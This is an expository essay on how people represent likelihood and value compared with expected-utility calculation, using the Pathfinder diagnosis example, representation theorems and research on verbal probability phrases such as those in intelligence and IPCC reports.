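# How People Represent and Make Decisions, Compared with Expected-Utility Calculation

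## How expected utility turns a decision into arithmetic

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. A person applying it gives each possible outcome of an option one number for how likely it is and another for how good it would be. They multiply the two numbers, add up the products for each option, and choose the option with the largest total. Economists use the theory to model what people choose, and computer scientists have built it into programs that advise doctors. Most people decide without this calculation, by talking the matter over, imagining how things might go, or weighing the reasons on each side.

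In *The Problem of Thinking Too Much*, Diaconis (2003) recalls wearing out his friends with talk of whether to leave Stanford for Harvard. One of them reminded him that he was a leading decision theorist and suggested that he list the costs and benefits and roughly calculate his expected utility. Diaconis replied, "Come on, Sandy, this is serious." The story is inconclusive, because he may have been wrong to refuse, or he may have been weighing chances and values all along without using numbers.

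### Probability times utility

A probability, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly an agent believes something. The numbers have to obey the probability axioms: for instance, the probability that one or other of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the agent. If an option has n possible outcomes, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and utilities u₁ to uₙ, its expected utility is

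EU = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (1994) remarks in *Decision Theory* that "probability-weighted utility" would be a more precise name for expected utility, and it would also keep beginners from thinking that the expected utility is what they should expect to get.

In the seventeenth century, people who studied games of chance used a version of the rule in which the outcomes were sums of money. In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli found a game for which this rule fails. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 1 gold coin if heads comes up on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds half a coin to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, and a player who maximized expected money would pay a whole fortune to play once. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli answered that an extra coin is worth less to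 somebody who already has many. He replaced the money in the formula with its value to the person, which is roughly where the idea of utility comes from.

### Treat now or wait?

Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani developed Pathfinder, a program begun in 1983 to help pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (1992), their paper, describes a hypothetical pathologist who has examined a patient's tissue and assigns a probability of 0.9 to mononucleosis, a benign infection, and 0.1 to Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that can look like it. Delaying treatment for Hodgkin's lowers the chance of long-term survival, but the treatment is highly invasive and would be pointless for a patient with mononucleosis. The paper doesn't assign utilities to this case, so the ones below are invented.

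| | Hodgkin's disease (0.1) | Mononucleosis (0.9) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat now | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.945 |
| Wait | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.940 |

The Pathfinder team measured the utility of a situation by the risk of death a person would accept to escape it. Their expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, imagined that he had Hodgkin's disease and that a colleague had mistaken it for mononucleosis. He then imagined a magic pill that would cure him with probability 1 − p and kill him, immediately and painlessly, with probability p. If he was indifferent to taking the pill at a given p, the utility of his situation was 1 − p. On this scale, a patient who assigns 0.40 to waiting with untreated Hodgkin's would accept up to a 60 percent chance of death from the pill to escape that situation, and a patient who assigns 0.95 to needless treatment would accept up to a 5 percent chance to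 avoid it.

Treating has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.945, and waiting has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.940. Treating is therefore the better choice by this measure, by 0.005, although the patient is probably not seriously ill.

That advice depends on the probability, q, that the patient has Hodgkin's disease. Treatment raises the patient's utility by 0.50 if the disease is Hodgkin's (0.90 against 0.40) and lowers it by 0.05 if it is not (0.95 against 1.00). The two options have equal expected utility when 0.50 × q = 0.05 × (1 − q), which gives q = 1/11, or about 0.09. If q is lower than that, the patient should wait.

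The advice is just as sensitive to the utilities. If a patient minds needless treatment slightly more, and rates it 0.94 instead of 0.95, the score for treating falls to 0.936 and the patient should wait. The Pathfinder team found that the diagnosis their program recommended could change significantly when they replaced utilities suited to one patient with utilities suited to another. They therefore had the program list the diseases with their probabilities and suggest which feature of the tissue to examine next, instead of recommending a diagnosis. In an informal study, the choice of feature depended much less on the utilities.

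### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Ranking the four outcomes is not enough to decide this case, because the formula also needs the distances between their utilities. If the utility of waiting with Hodgkin's rose from 0.40 to 0.60, the order of the outcomes would stay the same, but waiting would score 0.960 and have the higher expected utility. Some economists, the "ordinalists", doubted that such distances exist and, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts, wanted to give up utility as a numerical quantity. Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than a ranking. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

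They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning options whose prizes come with known probabilities. Their axioms, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives them, come to this:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: an agent who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C.
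- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent mixes two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, the order of preference between them does not change.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Somebody who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up with what they started with, minus the payments. This argument works well against circles of strict preference, but it is less clear that indifference has to be transitive. Hansson gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. He cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so he is indifferent between them, but he is not indifferent between the first cup and the last.

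Continuity seems wrong to many people when the worst outcome is death, because it implies that they would risk their lives for ten dollars if the chance of dying were small enough. The standard reply is that people cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though a car might hit them. Independence rests on the idea that a component shared by both lotteries cannot matter to the choice between them. Yet many people violate it in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised, and their choices do not seem foolish.

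The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility in the table by 100 and subtracting 40 changes the scores to 54.5 and 54.0 but leaves the advice the same. A utility therefore has no absolute size, and the theorem doesn't justify claiming that 0.95 for one patient is as good as 0.95 for another. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the open questions are about the axioms and how they relate to people.

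Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage began instead from preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on an unknown state of the world. He proved that anyone whose preferences meet his axioms ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique probability function for their beliefs and a utility function for their desires.

### What the encoding assumes

An encoding is the form in which a person or machine holds information. To use the formula, a decision-maker has to hold beliefs and values in a quite particular form, and then combine them in a particular way:

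- Each belief is one precise number. A pathologist who can say only that the chance of Hodgkin's disease is between 5 and 15 percent gets no verdict from the table, because the tipping point of 1/11 falls inside that range.
- All values go on one scale. A utility in Pathfinder had to cover length of life, pain, distress to the patient and family, and money. The team found that Nathwani would pay about $20 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, and used this rate to convert dollars into risk. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, that outcome got a utility of 0.999995.
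- Every pair of options is comparable. Hansson reports that he does not know whether he prefers the Goldberg Variations to Beethoven's Ninth, or the reverse, or finds them equally good, and philosophers disagree about whether rationality asks more of him.
- No outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. A person may still refuse to die for any sum of money, if extra money counts for less and less and its value has a ceiling. What the assumption excludes is refusing every chance of death, however tiny, for the sake of a smaller good.
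- Beliefs do not depend on desires. The pathologist's 0.1 has to be the same whether the patient dreads cancer or is past caring. One of Savage's axioms has this effect: the size of the prize that rides on an event makes no difference to how likely the agent thinks it is.
- Beliefs and values combine by multiplication and addition. Each outcome contributes its own product to the total, whatever the other outcomes of the option might be. That is how a 0.1 chance of gaining 0.50 outweighs a 0.9 chance of losing 0.05.

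According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the main alternatives to expected utility each drop or extend one of three components: real-valued utilities, precise probabilities, or the rule for combining them.

An expected-utility calculator does not need infinite precision. The theorem uses real numbers, whose decimals can go on forever, and no computer can store infinitely many decimals. Li even had to mark the test for whether two lotteries are equal as "noncomputable", which in Lean means that a proof may use the test but no program can run it. Pathfinder, a working decision-theoretic program, stored more than 14,000 probabilities, some of them around one in a million, in ordinary finite-precision arithmetic. Rounding does harm only when it is coarser than the margin between the options. For example, treating and waiting both score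 0.9 to one decimal place, which hides the difference between them. A person with rough probabilities and utilities could therefore still be an expected-utility calculator. The more interesting possibility is that people often represent likelihood and value with something other than numbers, or combine them in some other way.

### Representation, process and norm

Suppose a doctor sees the same tissue and starts treatment. We can ask three separate questions about this decision. The first is how the doctor represented it, whether as a probability of 0.1, as the phrase "could well be Hodgkin's", or as the memory of an earlier patient. The second is how the doctor got from there to a choice, perhaps by multiplying or perhaps by following a rule never to leave a suspected cancer untreated. The third is whether treatment was the right choice. The rule leads to the same choice as the table, but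 without any calculation. An economist could still describe that choice with probabilities and utilities. This would be an as-if representation, which does not imply that the doctor holds or computes such numbers. Whether the theorems justify any stronger claim about minds is disputed.

In the Pathfinder project, Heckerman and colleagues compared a simple probabilistic model with two other methods of combining evidence. The probabilistic model agreed best with the expert's diagnoses, and they concluded that it was also the most descriptive of the three. It was descriptive in the sense that it came closest to the expert's answers, but this agreement is weak evidence about how the expert reached them, because two reasoners can reach the same diagnosis in different ways.

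A normative decision theory is about how people should decide, and a descriptive one is about how they actually do. Hansson notes that "should" here refers only to rationality, with the decision-maker's goals already fixed. He says a descriptive theory fails if there is a decision problem in which most people act against it. A normative theory fails weakly, in his terms, if somebody could go against it without being irrational, and strictly if there is a problem in which nobody who followed it could be rational.

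Hansson thinks that a rational person might reject the option with the highest expected utility, at least when utility is a count of lives. In his example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 0.9 chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 0.001 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so expected utility favours sending the repairman. Hansson holds that a rational manager might refuse to send the repairman because doing so would be unfair to him.

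A defender can answer that if unfairness matters, it belongs in the description of the outcome, and its disutility may change which choice has the higher expected utility. This is a fair reply to the factory case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if redescribing the outcomes can justify any choice, no choice is irrational under the theory. Those who want to keep the theory as a standard have to limit which features of an outcome may count. Heckerman and colleagues accepted the standard. They regarded people's departures from decision theory as mistakes, such as a physician's forgetting how rare a disease is, and they built Pathfinder on the theory to correct them.

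### Advice that people can follow and dispute

Even good advice may be impossible to check. Here, a system is intelligible if its users can follow why it recommends something, predict what would change the recommendation, and dispute a step.

The part about prediction draws mainly on *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018), which calls a model intelligible if a user can tell how a change in the input would change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. This criterion is less demanding and more useful than other researchers' earlier proposal that a person should be able to work out the model's output for a given input. A program that judges the tone of a text by adding up weights for thousands of words is too large to run in one's head, but anyone can look up the weight of a single word and see what difference it makes. Similarly, the figure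 of 1/11 shows the patient how far the probability must fall before the advice changes.

Disputing a step is a separate matter, studied in recent work on "contestability". *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, with an expert's help if needed. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes two grounds for such a demand. In the patient's case, these are that she did not have Hodgkin's disease, or that the tissue never justified the judgement on which the decision was based. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) observes that even a correct recommendation can be worth contesting if faulty reasoning produced it, because the same fault may cause harm in the next case.

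The patient might also object to the utility of 0.95 for needless treatment, which no tissue sample can determine. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) treats intelligibility as a property of an exchange between two particular agents, and on that view the same table can be intelligible to a statistician but not to her. She can inspect every figure in it, but if what she knows is that the treatment made her brother miserable for a year, she has to turn that into a utility before she can say that 0.95 is too high.

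## What a numerical theory of choice says about the mind

Savage's theorem starts from a person's preferences and ends with numbers. It is tempting to take those numbers as a description of the person's mind, by an argument like this:

1. Ann's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. Some probability function and some utility function therefore reproduce her preferences, by way of the expected-utility formula.
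3. Ann therefore has those degrees of belief and those desires.

*Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth, 2023) describes Ramsey's method for measuring belief, which infers a person's probabilities from their preferences. Suppose winning a prize is worth 10 to Ann and winning nothing is worth 0. She is indifferent between a sure gift worth 3 and a ticket that wins the prize if it rains tomorrow. If she maximizes expected utility, the ticket is worth 10 times her probability of rain, so that probability is 0.3. If she doesn't, the 0.3 may not measure anything about her beliefs.

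### People who break the axioms

Real people do not reliably satisfy the axioms. Neth cites an experiment by Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) with two lotteries:

| | Prizes |
|---|---|
| Lottery A | 5% chance of $12, 5% chance of $14, 90% chance of $96 |
| Lottery B | 10% chance of $12, 5% chance of $90, 85% chance of $96 |

For any sum, A gives at least as good a chance as B of winning that much or more. Nobody who prefers more money to less and maximizes expected utility would pick B, yet most subjects did.

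Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, add another case. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. A defender of utility maximization can include the enjoyment of a bargain in these people's utilities, like the unfairness in the factory case. Meacham and Weisberg answer that utility is then just whatever remains of preference after we subtract belief, and "people maximize utility" is no longer an interesting claim.

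They find two weaker versions of the premise little more convincing. The first is that people satisfy the axioms approximately, but other equally abstract theories, such as cumulative prospect theory, in which people weight probabilities unevenly, approximate people's preferences more closely. The second is that the numbers would describe people's minds if their preferences did satisfy the axioms, but nobody has studied such people, so there is no evidence about what their minds would be like.

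Ann may still have degrees of belief. Someone who picks lottery B can still think rain unlikely, and Neth offers a way to find out how unlikely. We can ask Ann whether she would rather win a prize if it rains or if a coin lands heads. If she chooses the coin, she presumably thinks heads more likely than rain. Neth proves that enough comparisons of this kind, if they are orderly, determine a unique probability function, even for someone whose other choices violate the expected-utility formula and who finds most options incomparable. He suggests that the comparisons are psychologically real and that the numbers are only a device for talking about them.

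### Zynda's scale from 1 to 10

But even if Ann does satisfy the axioms, it doesn't follow that she has the beliefs and desires the theorem represents her as having. Meacham and Weisberg point out that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, though it is still a machine.

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. His example replaces each probability p with b = 9p + 1, so an impossible event gets 1 and a certain one gets 10. The change of range alone is not a problem, because the usual scale from 0 to 1 is a convention, according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

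Offer Ann a bet worth 10 to her if it rains and −4 if it stays dry, where refusing is worth 0. Her probability of rain is 0.3, so the bet has an expected utility of

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−4) = 0.2

and she takes it. On Zynda's scale her belief in rain is 3.7 and her belief in a dry day is 7.3. These are not just probabilities in bigger units, because they add up to 11, although it is certain that one or the other will happen and certainty is 10. The rule for combining them with utilities has to change too. For each outcome, multiply b by the utility and then subtract the utility once:

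(3.7 × 10 − 10) + (7.3 × (−4) + 4) = 27 − 25.2 = 1.8

That is nine times 0.2, and the new total is always nine times the old one, so the two methods rank every set of options identically. Changing the scale without changing the rule would not preserve the rankings. If Ann's probability of rain were 0.25, the bet would have an expected utility of −0.5 and she should refuse it, but multiplying and adding with the rescaled beliefs, 3.25 and 7.75, would give +1.5.

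The theorem's "unique" probability function is therefore unique only among descriptions that use the expected-utility formula, and sometimes not even among those. In *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), where the states and outcomes are part of the representation, many different probabilities and utilities can fit the same preferences.

### Does the change of scale change the belief?

Zynda concluded that the only real features of a person's beliefs are those that all these representations share, which seems to leave only how the person ranks events by likelihood. On this view, Ann thinks a dry day is more likely than rain, but there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks it is.

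Meacham and Weisberg think this concedes too much. You would hardly need to deliberate about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. You would need longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The natural explanation is that the first two beliefs differ greatly in strength while the second two differ only slightly, and a bare ranking can't represent the size of those differences.

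A more recent reply is that Zynda's numbers and ordinary probabilities describe the same beliefs. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper, compares them to two ways of recording length. We normally add the lengths of two rods laid end to end, but we could use a scale on which we multiply them. We would have to rewrite the laws of physics to match, but the rods would be no different. This seems right on measurement theorists' view, and it lets us still say that one thing is "much more likely" than another, because a gap of 0.3 between two probabilities is always a gap of 2.7 on Zynda's scale.

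The same paper describes other rival representations that differ in more than notation. Ben, for example, gives rain a probability of 0.6. Gains and losses matter half as much to him as to Ann if it rains, and 1.75 times as much if it stays dry. The bet is then worth 5 to him if it rains and −7 if it stays dry, so its expected value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−7) = 0.2, the same as for Ann. Ben will agree with Ann about every bet on tomorrow's weather, although he expects rain and she does not. Savage's theorem would assign Ann's probabilities to Ben, because it assumes that a prize is worth the same whatever the weather. Ben is a better counterexample than Zynda's to the inference from choices to beliefs, because he and Ann plainly disagree about more than notation.

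### Friedman's defence

In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used expected utility to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets, drawing a utility curve that bends both ways to allow for it. They expected readers to object that nobody consults "a wiggly utility curve" before gambling. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, quotes their answer that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities". They said the only test of the theory was whether its predictions were accurate enough for the purpose. Friedman later made the same point about expert billiard players, whose shots we might predict with mathematics that the players have never learned.

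A commentary on Mises Wire objects that, if a theory is judged only by its predictions, the only thing wrong with the phlogiston theory of combustion was that its predictions were inaccurate. An economist who wants to forecast insurance sales could accept that. But the as-if theory then has to predict well, and *Risky Curves* (Daniel Friedman, Isaac and colleagues, 2014) questions whether it does.

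Starmer also finds a difficulty in a second paper by Friedman and Savage, from 1952, which argues that the appeal of the axioms is indirect evidence for the theory because people tend not to flout principles they accept. Starmer replies that people may accept a principle without acting on it. Friedman and Savage therefore need evidence that people's principles govern their choices, and the obvious place to look for it is a theory of how the mind makes choices, which the as-if method was supposed to make unnecessary.

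### Belief as the best interpretation

Interpretivists see no gap between representation and reality. Their view, which philosophers associate with Donald Davidson and David Lewis, is that having a belief or desire consists in behaving in a way that makes the most sense if we attribute it to the person. If Ann's behavior makes the most sense when we attribute to her a 0.3 degree of belief that it will rain, then that is her degree of belief, whatever goes on in her neurons.

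How plausible this is depends on what counts as behaviour. If only choices count, Ann and Ben have the same beliefs, which is hard to accept. Meacham and Weisberg, following the philosopher David Christensen, also note that beliefs are tied to fear, memory and perception as well as to preference. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off a desk, and anyone who inferred their beliefs from that choice alone would get them wrong.

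An interpretivist can also consider what people say, what surprises them, and how long they hesitate. Ben will say that he expects rain, and a dry morning will surprise him. This broader interpretivism survives the objection, but under it the theorem no longer determines what anyone believes.

Defining "degree of belief" as whatever number the theorem produces does not help either. Meacham and Weisberg observe that people who break the axioms would then have no degrees of belief, and people who satisfy them would maximize expected utility by definition.

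### A standard for choices

Savage cared mainly about how people should decide, and he conceded that his theory was a crude account of how they do. A theorist who follows him can say that expected utility is a standard for judging choices and doesn't describe how anyone reaches them, much as a marking scheme for arithmetic doesn't cover whether pupils count on their fingers.

This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody calculates, but it also limits which choices the theory can count as irrational. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Jones, whose own beliefs and desires favor drinking the glass of whisky in front of him, but who pours it down the sink. If rationality requires only that his choices fit some set of probabilities and utilities, his choice is not irrational, because it fits the probabilities and utilities of a puritan.

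Neth raises a related problem. Telling Ann to maximize expected utility is pointless if we can work out her probabilities only by assuming that she already does. Some philosophers reply that the theory's only advice is to obey the axioms. Neth admits that he has no decisive objection to this, but thinks it makes the theory largely irrelevant to people, since everyone is bound to break some principle of choice. Anyone advising a particular patient has to get probabilities and utilities from somebody, as the Pathfinder team did with the magic pill, so the form in which that person holds them matters.

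### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in *Vision* (1982) that we can explain an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, what representations and procedure it uses, and what hardware carries out the procedure. Zynda's example fits this scheme, because a machine that stores 3.7 for rain and one that stores 0.3 can compute the same thing, and even have the same belief, with different encodings.

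A procedure can also work without probabilities. In the Hodgkin's case, treating beats waiting if the chance of the disease is above 1/11. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 percent of patients whose tissue samples contain a certain kind of cell have Hodgkin's, compared with 2 percent of other patients. A doctor who knows nothing else about the patients and maximizes expected utility will treat only those with the cell. A doctor who has only learned the rule "if you see that cell, treat" will make the same choices without storing any probabilities or utilities or doing any arithmetic.

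The two doctors agree only while circumstances stay the same. A patient who has the cell but dreads needless treatment might rate it 0.70 instead of 0.95. Treating now would then score 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.76, and waiting would score 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 1.00 = 0.82. The doctor who calculates would wait, while the doctor who follows the rule would still treat.

### Evidence for a different encoding

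People's mistakes, like their choices in changed circumstances, can show which procedure they are using. In the experiment with the two lotteries, B has two large prizes and one small one, while A has one large prize and two small ones. People who look mainly at the prizes and pay little attention to the percentages would lean towards B, which may be why so many chose it. People who think in words should make different mistakes. If they regard chances of 12 and 18 percent as both "unlikely", they will choose between the two at random, whereas people with a slightly noisy number in mind will pick the better chance more often than not.

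Response times can help distinguish two procedures when they differ in which cases take longer. The doctor with the rule should take no longer over a patient near the tipping point of 1/11 than over any other. A doctor who compares two rough totals should slow down as the totals get closer. A doctor who weighs reasons on each side should also slow down in close cases, so slowness in those cases does not by itself show that a doctor is using numbers.

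Researchers can distinguish some of these possibilities by hiding the information and recording the order in which people uncover it. A person who multiplies needs each probability together with its payoff, whereas the doctor with the rule can look for the cell and then stop.

Changes in wording help test whether people represent choices as the expected-utility formula does, because the formula doesn't include wording. "A 10 percent chance of Hodgkin's" and "a 90 percent chance of a benign infection" describe the same patient and give the formula the same inputs. If people choose differently depending on which description they hear, they may be keeping in mind something that those inputs leave out. They may also be drawing a sensible inference, for instance that a doctor who mentions the cancer first is worried about it, and an experimenter has to rule this out.

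Brain recordings provide limited evidence about how people represent probability. A neural signal that rises linearly with a probability p also rises linearly with 9p + 1, so recording it could not show which scale the brain uses. It could distinguish either scale from a code that changes in steps, as a verbal one would. Researchers would have to vary the probability of a prize separately from its size, or they might mistake a response to the size for a response to the probability. A signal may also track probability without the brain using it to choose. Researchers can test this by disrupting the signal and seeing whether choices change.

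## Uncertainty in words, ranges and descriptions

People who reason aloud about something uncertain hardly ever use numbers. Henrion and Druzdzel, in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, recorded people working out whether a man who starts sneezing in a stranger's house is catching a cold or is allergic to a cat. Most could easily tell that a cold was about as likely as not, or that paw prints on the furniture made a cold less likely, but they almost never gave a figure. Someone who says "about as likely as not" may still have a rough 0.5 in mind, so the recordings don't show whether people held their beliefs as numbers.

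### How likely is "unlikely"?

In March 1951 American intelligence officers reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent answered that he had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

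Kent drew up a table of standard meanings. "Almost certain" was 93 percent, give or take 6, "probable" was 75 percent, give or take 12, and "unlikely" was about one chance in four. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to see whether the phrases had agreed meanings. His test was whether at least 70 percent of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. These are some of the analysts' results:

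| Phrase | Most common answer | Answers within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Such disagreement could arise even if each person had an exact private meaning for each phrase. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, tested whether these meanings are exact. They showed people pairs of spinners with different chances of winning and asked which spinner better matched a phrase, such as "doubtful", and by how much. From the answers they built a membership function, which gives each probability a score from 0 (the phrase does not fit at all) to 1 (it fits perfectly). The scores need not add up to 1, because a phrase can fit several probabilities equally well.

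Most people's functions covered a wide range of probabilities. The researchers also asked for the lowest and highest probability that each phrase could stand for. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) reports that the typical gap between the two was about 0.1 for "almost certain" and more than 0.5 for "possible". People's functions also differ in shape. In a later experiment, two thirds of the functions for "unlikely" peaked at a low probability and fell on both sides, but a quarter kept rising as the probability approached zero.

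This matters for the patient choosing between treating and waiting, because treatment is better only if the chance of Hodgkin's disease is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. One pathologist might call the disease "unlikely" and mean 5 percent, in which case waiting is better, scoring 0.970 against 0.948 for treating. Another might use the same word to mean 20 percent, in which case treating is better, scoring 0.940 against 0.880 for waiting. Harris, Jenkins and colleagues (2022) found that ear, nose and throat surgeons preferred to describe risks in words, and that both surgeons and laypeople varied considerably in how they interpreted the surgeons' most frequent phrases.

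### Glossaries and context

Defining probability words in a glossary does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as above 90 percent, "likely" as above 66 percent, "unlikely" as below 33 percent and "very unlikely" as below 10 percent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the IPCC intended. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70 percent.

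Letting people look up the official definitions made only a small difference. Printing a numerical range beside each phrase worked better, reducing the share of estimates outside the official ranges from 53 to 41 percent. The median estimate for "very unlikely" fell from 33 to 17 percent, which is still above the official maximum. Fordham University described similar results from a later study in 24 countries, where the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean about 70 percent. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) based a glossary on how people already used the phrases, and it worked better than the IPCC's.

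Even if the patient knew exactly what each term meant, she couldn't tell from the IPCC's "unlikely" whether her probability was above or below 1/11, because the term covers everything from 0 to 33 percent. A finer scale might help. Henrion and Druzdzel's program for explaining probabilities translates 0.08 as "very unlikely" and 0.1 as "unlikely", so a patient who knew its vocabulary could tell which side of the threshold she was on. But the boundary between those phrases just happens to fall near 1/11, and a different utility for needless treatment would move the threshold.

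People also interpret a probability phrase differently depending on the event it describes. Under the US National Weather Service's rules, a "chance" of rain means 30 to 50 percent. Budescu and Wallsten describe an experiment in which weather forecasters read "chance" as 39 percent, on average, when it referred to a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, but as 18 percent when it referred to life-threatening effects of a flu shot. The forecasters presumably drew on what they already knew about ankles and vaccines. If so, the number a person assigns to a phrase reflects both the phrase's meaning and their own beliefs about the event.

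### Agreement on order

People agree more on the order of probability phrases, from least to most likely, than on the probability each one expresses. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 21 articles on 35 phrases. The average estimates were spread fairly evenly from 7 percent for "impossible" to 95 percent for "definite", but for 29 of the phrases the studies differed by more than chance would explain. The paper cites an earlier comparison of British, Greek and Malaysian participants, which found that the order of 23 phrases was fairly stable across countries, although the numbers differed considerably.

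People agree less about phrases with similar meanings. Adam Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (2026) reports the results of an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants. Nobody thought "almost no chance" was more likely than "will happen", but participants split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely. Interpretations varied most for "realistic possibility", which in British official usage means a 40 to 50 percent chance.

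Most volunteers in the IPCC experiment gave probability estimates that put at least one pair of the IPCC's phrases in the wrong order. That result probably exaggerates the confusion, because the researchers had reworded some sentences into double negatives, such as "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". A reader who worked out that warming was likely, and gave the probability of warming instead of the probability of no warming, would assign a high number to "unlikely".

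Verbal probabilities may be imprecise labels for positions on a single scale. In an experiment that Budescu and Wallsten review, people had to decide as fast as they could which of two expressions meant the higher probability. They took longer when the two probabilities were closer, whether they were comparing two words, two numbers or one of each. We would expect this if people place words and numbers on the same internal scale. The result isn't conclusive, though, because people also take longer to order letters that are closer together in the alphabet, and letters have no magnitude.

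### What words add

A word can be more accurate than a number if it shows how vague the speaker's opinion is. A forecaster who says "70 percent" on a hunch may suggest that she has better evidence than she does. Budescu and Wallsten report a survey of 442 students in which 65 percent preferred to give their own judgements in words, while 70 percent preferred to receive other people's in numbers. The students wanted numbers from others because numbers are precise, and many would use numbers themselves when they had solid evidence or the occasion was important.

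It is less clear whether people also judge better in words. The psychologist Alf Zimmer argued that forcing people to give numbers makes them work in an unfamiliar way, which exposes them to bias, and his participants seemed less biased when they answered in words. But they chose from only about five phrases, and Zimmer did not directly compare them with people who answered in numbers.

John Fox (2003), in *Probability, logic and the cognitive foundations of rational belief*, argues that "possible", "plausible" and "probable" mark different kinds of support, not just different amounts. Something is possible if known constraints allow it, plausible if it is consistent with theory but has no direct evidence, and probable if there is evidence for it. For example, Hodgkin's disease is possible in anyone with lymph nodes. It becomes plausible in a young adult with a painless swelling in the neck,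 and probable when the tissue contains suspicious cells, even if its numerical probability is then only 0.3.

Fox finds the same pattern in guidelines on chemicals that may cause cancer, which use "equivocal" for a risk with evidence on both sides. A toxicologist might give a probability of 0.5 both to a compound that nobody has tested and to one with strong studies pointing in opposite directions. The number alone would not show this difference, which matters to anyone deciding what to study next. Fox suggests that our large vocabulary of uncertainty lets speakers summarize their reasons without listing them, and he cites earlier work that defined some of these words by the arguments for and against a claim.

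One objection is that all this describes language rather than belief. Teigen (2025) distinguishes how likely a phrase makes an event sound from its "directionality", or whether it draws attention to the event happening or not happening. "There is a chance that it's Hodgkin's" and "it's doubtful that it's Hodgkin's" could both express a belief of 0.1. A doctor might choose the first to persuade a patient to have another test and the second to calm her. Fox acknowledges that some logicians regard such words as stylistic decoration and some social scientists regard them as conversational conventions. His main evidence for a deeper role is the size and variety of the vocabulary, but people would need a large vocabulary to talk about evidence even if they stored their beliefs as numbers.

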